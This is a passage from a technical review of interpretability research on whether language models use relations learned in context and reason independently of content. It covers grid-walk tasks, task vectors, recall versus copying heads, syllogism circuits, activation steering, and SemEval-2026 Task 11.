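A better test requires something that the walk doesn't show directly. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation inert in a given context if researchers can read it from the model's states but it has no causal effect on the response. They tested four open-weight models, three from Gemma 3 plus OLMo 2 13B, on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. In all four, the states came to reflect the arrangement, though in some cases the fit later worsened as the text grew longer.

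The first task was still to name a neighbour of the last word. When the walk was in the model's own reply and the model only had to continue it, all four models reliably chose a valid word. When the walk was in the user's message and the model had to answer in a new reply, they often failed, although only a few tokens separated the walk from the answer. Poor encoding can't explain the difference, because the arrangement was encoded at least as well in the user's message as in the reply. Longer walks did not help.

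The second task, adaptive world modelling, adds a rule, such as that the second word in a pair is two places below the first on the grid. After the walk, the prompt gives pairs that follow the rule, usually ten, and then a new first word whose pair the model has to complete. The two words in a pair are never next to each other in the walk, so the model cannot get the answer by literal induction.

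The open models did poorly. Their best results, on the four-by-four grid, were about 40% for both one-step and two-step rules, not far above what guessing could achieve. With a one-step rule, picking a random neighbour would be right 33% of the time. With the two-step rule, the six example pairs in the prompt used 12 of the 16 words. A model that avoided those words and the query would have three left to guess from, so it would also be right 33% of the time.

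When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some of the open models exceeded 75% on the same grid, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The words' states also reflected the grid less well in the example pairs than in the walk, as if the model had not carried the arrangement over to the part of the prompt where it was needed.

Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can reason in writing before they answer. Several did much better on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt stated the coordinates, and they could often recognise that a walk came from a grid. All four models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

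A model can therefore encode a new relation without being able to use it. Researchers who looked only at the internal layout would have credited these models with an ability they did not show. This is not surprising if the layout is largely a by-product of copying, because nothing in training would then have required later layers to use it as a map.

### Practice on other grids

The failure depends on the prompt. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) places up to 32 demonstrations before the problem. Each demonstration has its own walk, example pairs and answer, and uses a graph of the same shape with the words in different places. Accuracy on the two-step rule improved in all nine models tested. Lepori and colleagues had tried three demonstrations without success, but those demonstrations kept every word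 in the same place on the graph.

In three Qwen3 models, linear probes could tell which words were neighbours about equally well with and without demonstrations, so the demonstrations did not improve the encoding. Probes trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without any, which suggests that the information had moved to other directions in the model's state. Matsutani and colleagues then removed the directions that encoded the layout and, for comparison, an equal number of random directions. Removing the layout did more harm than removing random directions, and the difference was greater when the prompt included demonstrations, so the models relied on the layout more in that case.

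This is some of the better evidence that a pretrained model can use a relation it has just encountered. The demonstrations placed the words differently, so they could not reveal the answer. They might have taught the model to avoid words that had already appeared in the example pairs, but that shortcut doesn't depend on the layout, so it would not explain why removing the layout did extra harm. However, the demonstrations did give the model practice at the task, so only the arrangement of the words was new in the final problem. The comparison also doesn't show whether the model uses the same components for familiar relations.

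### Rules of invented languages

Zimmerman and colleagues provide behavioural evidence that models can apply unfamiliar rules. They described each rule in plain English, gave no sample outputs, and designed the rules so that ordinary word statistics would often favour a wrong answer. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a Llama 3 base model, and Qwen3 with and without written reasoning, and collected 50 outputs per rule from each.

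One experiment checked whether models merely repeat unusual material from the prompt. Every prompt asked for a story of about 20 sentences. Some also listed letter pairs that are rare in English, either with an instruction to write ordinary English or as the building blocks of a new language. The table gives the median share of a story's letter pairs that were on the list.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | OLMo 2 | Qwen3 with reasoning |
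|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| List, but ordinary English requested | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| List as the building blocks of a new language | 56.6% | 70.7% | 62.9% |

The same list had very different effects depending on the instruction, so exposure to the letters explains little of the result. Llama 3 was the exception, as it hardly used the rare pairs even when instructed to.

The translation rules are a stricter test because each translation can be compared with a known correct answer. In one language, the endings -qw, -jx and -kz mark the past, present and future. In the other, the past is -jx, the present -kz and the future -qw. A verb ending in -qw must get -jx in translation, and a model that copied the ending would turn the past into the future. The tense rule is one of about 15 constraints that the model has to apply together. All the models' translations were closer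 to the correct answer than random strings were.

A harder version has about 17 constraints and replaces letters with digits and punctuation that do not occur in the prompt. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the median score was 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo 2 and Llama 3. The unfamiliar symbols may explain much of the drop, but the extra constraints could also have contributed.

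Qwen3 with reasoning sometimes matched the answer key exactly, which would be very hard to do with associations between particular words. But only the combination of parts in each rule is new, since many texts discuss tense, possession and word order. The prompt also states the rule, so the model does not have to infer it from examples, as it does in the grid task. Written reasoning lets a model apply the constraints one at a time, so a correct translation does not show which of the model's components produced it.

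Success on much harder tasks has the same limitation as evidence. In 2026, AI models proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Simple lookup therefore cannot fully explain how such systems work, but a proof does not identify the circuit that a model uses for any one task.

### Mappings that one vector cannot express

If models handled new relations with the same components as familiar ones, the methods that isolated "capital of" and "opposite of" should also work for new relations. One of these methods compresses the examples in a prompt into a single task vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* gives a mathematical reason why this method must fail for some mappings.

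The argument treats a task vector as a single example, blended from all the examples in the prompt. In the simplified transformer that the paper analyses, a model that has seen only the pair x₁ and y₁ answers a query q with

answer = y₁ (x₁ · q)

The part in brackets is a single number, so every answer is a multiple of y₁. Suppose a task requires the model to turn x into y and y into x, as in swapping upper and lower case. Both x and y must then be multiples of y₁, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the mapping to both sides gives x = cy = c²x, so c must be 1 or −1. The vector can therefore express a two-way mapping only if y equals x or −x.

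The researchers tested this on Llama 7B with prompts of ten examples. Some prompts contained a mapping in one direction, and others mixed both directions.

| Mapping | One direction, examples | One direction, task vector | Both directions, examples | Both directions, task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a → A | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| go → going | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| dog → dogs | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |
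| hello → ciao | 84% | 78% | 70% | 47% |

The vector worked almost as well as the examples in one direction but much less well when the directions were mixed. In the first task, it usually produced the right letter, but whether the letter was upper or lower case was unpredictable. The exceptions were copying (y = x), where the vector scored 98%, and antonyms (which the paper treats as y = −x), where it scored 73%.

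When the prompt includes examples, the model does something that a single vector cannot reproduce. A task vector's failure on a new relation is therefore weak evidence that the model has not formed the relation. A task vector that succeeds on capitals may still miss some of what the model can do with examples. The proof covers only simplified transformers, though the results for Llama are consistent with it.

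A learned transform, a more elaborate replacement for the examples, has a similar limit. *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't* (Jhingran, 2026) used one to give GPT-2 task information for changing the forms of words. On tasks such as turning past-tense verbs into the present, GPT-2 reached 78–92% accuracy with the transform and 13–48% with ten ordinary examples. But the transform failed completely on tasks left out of its training, and it could not replace the examples for memorised word pairings.

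### Recognising a task and learning one

Yang and colleagues' study of classification prompts provides the most direct evidence on shared components. They scored every attention head for task recognition, which promotes the possible labels in general, and for task learning, which favours the correct one.

Suppose, for example, that the output directions for "positive" and "negative" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and that a head adds (3, 1, 2) to the state when the answer is "positive". The head's recognition score is the length of the part of this vector that lies in the plane of the two label directions, √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16. Its learning score is the advantage it gives the correct label, 3 − 1 = 2, divided by 3.16, or about 0.63. A head that adds (3, 3, 0) has a higher recognition score, 4.24, but a learning score of 0.

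In Llama 3 8B, the researchers separately ablated the top 3% of recognition heads and the top 3% of learning heads across seven datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, most answers were still valid labels, but accuracy fell by about 30%.

They then scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left no mapping to learn, and ablating the learning heads made almost no difference. When they instead replaced labels such as "negative" and "positive" with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", ablating the recognition heads had little effect, but ablating the learning heads did about as much harm as it had with the original labels. The learning heads therefore keep their role when the labels change. This is only a limited form of content independence, because the relation between a review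 and its sentiment is still familiar.

The comparison across datasets gives less support to a general mechanism. The recognition heads were largely the same across datasets, but the learning heads, which select the correct answer, varied widely. Since the learning heads differ even among familiar tasks, there is little reason to assume that a new relation would use the same ones as a familiar relation. Researchers could test this by identifying the learning heads on a familiar relation and ablating them while the model solves the grid task with demonstrations. If accuracy fell much more than after ablating random heads from the same layers, the two tasks would share at least some of the components that produce the answer.

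## Content that contradicts what the model has learned

Suppose a prompt reads "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Familiarity-based retrieval would produce "Warsaw" and following the prompt would produce "London", so researchers can measure how strongly each model component favours each city. Nonsense trios lack this contrast because retrieval should favour no answer, and a weak preference for the right one is hard to interpret.

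But a model can also answer "London" by copying. If it begins its answer with "The capital of Poland is", an induction head can supply the word that followed the same phrase in the prompt. Testing with a false capital therefore shows whether the model relied on recall or on the prompt, but not whether it used abstraction or copying.

### Heads that recall and heads that copy

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, wrote 62,992 prompts that each replaced a country's capital with another country's. Pythia 1.4B answered with the learned capital 43% of the time and the false one 26%. The researchers calculated how much each attention head's output favoured one city over the other. For example, a head that adds 2.0 to the logit of "Warsaw" and 0.5 to that of "London" favours the learned answer by 1.5. They identified one "memory head",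 which consistently favoured the learned capital, and one "in-context head", which favoured the false one.

Multiplying the memory head's values by −0.7 raised the share of false capitals to 86.2% and cut the share of learned ones to 4%. A negative factor reverses the head's contribution instead of removing it, so the head suppresses whatever it normally promotes. The result therefore shows that this head can control the answer, but not that the model's recall normally depends on it. Strengthening the same head raised the share of learned capitals only from 43% to 50%.

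The memory head does not seem to carry a general signal to answer from memory. The words it promotes most are largely geographical. When Yu and colleagues applied the same setting to other facts, such as which company developed a product, the model gave both the learned and the false answers less often.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the behavioural part of this work on 31 models in *Memory vs. Context?*. Larger models tended to favour the learned capital, but changes to the prompt sometimes had large effects. In Qwen3 14B, replacing the question with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the share of learned answers by as much as 95 percentage points. In Pythia 2.8B, inserting about 128 tokens on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of false capitals from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same filler often had the opposite effect.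 Fouilhé and colleagues also cite Li et al. (2025), who found that memory heads and context heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly.

The relation stays "capital of" through all of these changes, so an answer of "Warsaw" is weak evidence that the model failed to represent the prompt's content. The choice between prompt and memory may have its own mechanism. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes work by Minder et al. (2025), who fine-tuned models to choose between the two and found a single direction in one layer that continuously adjusts the choice. The outcome also depends on how well the model has learned the fact. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), a Llama model followed the prompt about 85% of the time for the facts it was least certain of and 54% for those it was most certain of.

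Copying itself appears to work in much the same way across relations. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, used prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The first sentence is true, so nothing here contradicts what the model has learned, but "Tokyo" still becomes more likely because it has just appeared in the same phrase. Researchers call this contextual entrainment. In Llama 3.1 8B, Zheng and Shi searched for 80 heads whose removal restores the lead of the right answer:

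recovery = gain in the lead after ablation ÷ loss caused by the distractor

If the first sentence cuts the lead of "Beijing" over "Tokyo" from 6 to 2 and ablation brings it back to 5, recovery is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. Heads found on a mixture of 19 relations had an average recovery of 1.46, slightly above the 1.40 for heads found on the relation being tested. Of the 80 heads from the mixture, 75 were also on at least one single-relation list. Still, heads found on one relation worked better on that relation than heads found on others.

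These heads copy answers for many relations. Such copying could also produce "London" in the Polish prompt, although Zheng and Shi did not test false statements. A task can show more than copying only if its answer follows from the prompt but does not come after a matching phrase.

### A circuit for syllogisms

Syllogisms meet this requirement. In "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", the next letter should be "C", while copying the letter that followed "All A are" in the first premise gives "B".

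Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for the circuit that completes such arguments in GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 384 attention heads. Their score is the logit of "C" minus the logit of "B", so it is positive when the model gives the right answer the higher logit. They altered the prompt in two ways. First, they replaced the second "B" with a new letter, as in "All A are B. All D are C", which breaks the chain and makes "B" the right continuation. Patching between this prompt and the intact one locates the heads that respond to the repeated middle term. Second, they replaced all the letters to find the heads that carry particular letters to the end of the prompt.

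The circuit has four parts:

1. Copying the first premise. Heads in layers 9 to 12 attend to the first "B" and carry it to the last position, which favours the wrong answer.
2. Detecting the repetition. Four induction heads in layers 5 to 7 work at the second "B" and match it with the first.
3. Suppression. A head in layer 11 works at the position of "C". It attends to the second "B" and writes information that lowers the score of "B". Its weights show the same effect for the whole alphabet: it lowers the score of whichever letter it attends to.
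4. Moving the answer. Later heads, mostly from layer 14 onwards, carry the information at "C" to the last position, and the prediction shifts from "B" to "C".

With letters, the circuit was necessary, and its heads alone were enough to match the full model's score. The same was true when numbers replaced the letters or "Each … is" replaced "All … are".

The circuit works for any letters, but it computes something narrower than logical inference. It suppresses a repeated term and promotes one that has not been repeated. In "All B are A. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", the repeated term is also "B", so the same steps should favour "C", even though it does not follow that all A are C.

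Kim and colleagues also tested the circuit on 15 valid forms of syllogism. It was sufficient for all five without a negation and for none of the ten with one. They describe the mechanism as a kind of error correction, distinct from the systematic use of inference rules. A component can therefore be content-independent and still compute a different relation from the one the task was meant to test.

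### The same circuit with true and false premises

Kim and colleagues then put words in place of the letters, with 90 prompts of each kind.

| Terms | Example | Is the circuit necessary? | Is it sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | All A are B. All B are C. | Yes | Yes |
| Words, true premises | All men are humans. All humans are mortal. | Yes | Yes |
| Words, false premises | All pilots are people. All people are blond. | Yes | No |

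The necessity results show that the model uses at least part of the same mechanism for arbitrary and familiar content, which studies of arbitrary tokens had not shown. The researchers found the heads in tests with meaningless letters, and removing those heads also impaired the model on everyday words, whether or not the premises were true.

A further test changed the argument's subject, which doesn't affect the answer. If all men are humans and all humans are mortal, then all men are mortal, and the argument works equally well with any other group in place of men. With letters, the average change in score was 0.00. With words, the score fell by 0.66, which the researchers report as about 300% of the original score. This implies that the score fell from about 0.22 to about −0.44, which would mean the model on average preferred the middle term.

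The spread around both averages was wide, at ±0.64 for letters and ±1.27 for words. Changing a letter moved the score on individual prompts, but the increases and decreases cancelled out to an average of 0.00. The subject therefore had no systematic effect, although the score was not fully independent of it. Changing a word moved the score in one direction on average, as would happen if the model partly relied on a learned link between "men" and "mortal".

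Kim and colleagues conclude that the model has a content-independent mechanism, but that other attention heads contaminate it with knowledge from training. The result of the sufficiency test does not quite fit this account. The test disables every head outside the circuit. If those heads only added misleading beliefs, disabling them should have helped the model with false premises, but the circuit alone did worse than the full model. Some of the outside heads must therefore support the right answer when the premises are false. Perhaps the feed-forward layers, which the test left intact, push towards familiar answers and these heads counteract them.

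Similar suppression appears in other models, including Pythia 410M and Llama 3.2 1B. Qwen 2.5 has a variant that works at the last position. All of these models have at most 1.5 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much of the circuit remains in current models. Evidence from the GPT-2 family is mixed. Individual heads contributed in more complex ways as the models grew, and the largest version did worse with letters but better with words.

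### What contamination means for the criterion

"Content-independent but contaminated" could mean two things. The circuit may do the same work whatever the words are, while other components bias the model towards the familiar answer. The circuit then meets the definition of content independence, even though the model's answers depend on content. Alternatively, the circuit's own heads may respond differently to believable and unbelievable words, and to that extent the circuit fails the definition. For example, the suppression head might attend less to "people" when the premise is "All people are blond".

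The subject test measures the whole model's output, so it cannot show whether the effect passes through the circuit or comes from outside it. A better test would change the subject while holding the circuit's heads at their original outputs. If the score still fell by about 0.66, the effect would come from outside the circuit. If the score no longer fell, the effect would pass through the circuit.

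### Steering a model away from content effects

A content effect is a change in the accuracy of reasoning that depends on how believable the material is. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, tried to reduce it by adding a vector to the model's state. They asked models whether syllogisms were valid, using arguments that were valid or invalid and plausible or implausible in every combination. The vector is the average difference between states that led to right answers and states that led to wrong ones:

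new state = old state + α × (average state when right − average state when wrong)

α sets the strength and direction of the push. With the best value of α for each model, accuracy in Llama 3.2 1B rose from 58% to 74%, and the content effect fell from 44 points to 6. In Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy hardly changed, and the content effect fell from 5.4 points to 1.0. The 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models did not benefit.

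The measure makes these figures hard to interpret. It averages the difference in accuracy between plausible and implausible arguments with the difference between valid and invalid arguments of equal plausibility. A model that always answered "valid" would score 0 on the first and 100 on the second. Its content effect would be 50 and its accuracy 50%, even though it ignores content. Llama 3.2 1B started not far from those values, so much of its improvement may come from correcting a preference for one answer. The direction of steering supports this reading, since negative values of α generally improved accuracy on valid arguments and positive values on invalid ones.

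Valentino and colleagues used this pattern to help the models that had not responded. They compared the model's state with stored states from labelled examples, estimated whether the argument was valid, and set the direction of the push accordingly. Accuracy in Llama 3.2 3B rose from 78% to 93%, and the content effect fell from 17.5 to 4.0. The model's state evidently contained information about validity that its answers did not fully reflect. But the procedure used the labelled examples to choose which answer to push for, so the gain is not evidence that the model's own reasoning became independent of content.

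The vectors transferred unevenly to other tasks. On ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises, steering raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B from 49.6% to 53.6% but lowered that of Gemma 2 9B from 62.2% to 52.2%. Vectors that strengthened a general reasoning mechanism should have transferred better.

### SemEval-2026 Task 11

SemEval, a long-running series of competitions in language processing, included a task in 2026 on separating formal reasoning from content. Entrants had to judge whether syllogisms were valid, in English or in a set of 12 languages, and in some subtasks also pick out the relevant premises. In one training example, the conclusion that every canine is a mammal is true but does not follow from the premises, so the right answer is "invalid".

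Several successful systems achieved content independence by judging validity outside the language model. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) used a model to help identify the form of each argument, then checked whether that form was in a table of the 24 valid ones. They got a perfect combined score on the main English subtask. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model translates each sentence into a logical formula, and a theorem prover checks whether the conclusion follows.

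The second team also tested what happens when the model does more of the work. These results are for English validation data:

| Who decides whether the argument is valid | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem prover, from the model's formulas | 95.8% | 2.3 |
| The model, from the original sentences | 84.2% | 14.7 |
| The model, from its own formulas | 79.2% | 20.2 |

Translation into logic did not make the model's own judgments less dependent on content. The formulas still revealed the content through recognisable names, such as "electronicdevice". In *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced real-world entities with abstract placeholders in some of the training data. Their fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model reached 96.3% accuracy without a theorem prover. This is behavioural evidence that a model can learn to rely more on form, but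 it does not show whether the training strengthened an existing circuit or created a new one.

The competition also exposed a statistical problem with demanding a content effect of zero. The English test set had only 191 arguments, about 48 in each combination of validity and plausibility. Kartáč and colleagues calculated what a system with no bias at all would score by chance:

expected content effect ≈ 200 × √(a(1 − a) ÷ πN)

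Here a is accuracy and N is the number of arguments in each group. With 98% accuracy and 48 arguments per group, the result is about 2.3 points. Only four submissions to this subtask had a content effect significantly larger than that of an unbiased system with the same accuracy.

### Shuffled alphabets

A similar dispute concerns letter-string puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, where the normal alphabetical order that the model has learned favours a wrong answer. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) found that GPT models did much worse on these than on puzzles with the normal alphabet, while people did about equally well on both. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that a shuffled alphabet also requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which is a separate difficulty for language models. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it performed about as well as people.

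Contradictory content can therefore make a task harder in ways that have nothing to do with the relation. Opiełka and colleagues linked Llama 70B's failures on shuffled alphabets to a missing representation of "next", but this added difficulty could also explain them.

### People also reason worse with unbelievable content

The main objection to content independence as a criterion is that people would fail it too. In psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, participants see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and are given the rule that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. They choose which cards to turn over to check the rule. The right choices are D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but people often choose 3 instead of 7. Many more succeed at a version with the same logic, in which the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the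 cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16".

Beliefs similarly affect how people judge syllogisms, an effect known as belief bias. In an experiment by Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compared people with several models, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, on new versions of these tasks. Both people and models judged syllogisms more accurately when belief and logic agreed. Content made little difference to either group's accuracy on simple inferences, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas. People and most of the models did better on the selection task when the rules were realistic.

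The size and direction of the content effect can vary in both people and models. *Exploring Reasoning Biases in Large Language Models Through Syllogism* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2024) reports human accuracy of 51% on multiple-choice syllogisms that agreed with common beliefs and 60% on those that did not. Llama 2 70B scored 62.5% and 35% on the same two groups in English, but 62.5% and 80% in Japanese. The comparison used only 80 problems in total, and the groups may have differed in logical difficulty as well as in believability.

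If people are capable of abstract reasoning despite these errors, a model's errors cannot show that it lacks the capacity. The best defense of the criterion is that it applies to components, not to accuracy. Content can affect how well a mechanism performs even if the mechanism does not operate on that content. In *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026), nine models answered questions about 100 Wikipedia passages and about versions in which invented names, dates and numbers replaced the real ones. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, all nine did worse on the invented versions, by up to 15.7 points for some types of question. But when models failed on an invented version, they rarely gave the answer from the original passage, so familiarity helped them in some way other than by supplying the answer.

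This reply is limited because content can also determine which mechanism a reasoner uses. Someone who solves the drinking version of Wason's task might apply the same logic as in the card version, only more reliably, or might use what they know about enforcing rules without considering the logical form. Psychologists have proposed such special mechanisms, and accuracy alone cannot rule them out. In models, researchers can check whether the mechanism is the same by intervening on the same attention heads with different content, as Kim and colleagues did.

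### A graded criterion

Content independence is a matter of degree. Under a yes-or-no criterion, an attention head that loses a tenth of its effect when the content is unbelievable would count the same as one that loses all of it.

A graded criterion would measure how much of a component's effect remains when the content changes. The table gives invented figures for two models in which a head suppresses the middle term of a syllogism.

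| | Reduction in the middle term's logit, letters | Reduction, false premises | Model's accuracy, letters | Model's accuracy, false premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 95% | 60% |
| Model 2 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 95% | 60% |

The two models' answers show the same content effect. In the first model, the head keeps 85% of its effect, so it is largely independent of content, and most of the loss of accuracy must come from somewhere else. In the second, the head keeps only 15% of its effect and depends heavily on whether the premises are believable.

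A graded criterion has no natural threshold. A component that retrieves associations could get a moderate score if the new words resemble the old ones, and small differences between scores may be noise. Contradictory content can supply a minimum requirement. When the stored association favours a different answer from the one the relation gives, the component must still push towards the relation's answer. A component that only retrieves the association would push towards the associated answer, however familiar the words are.
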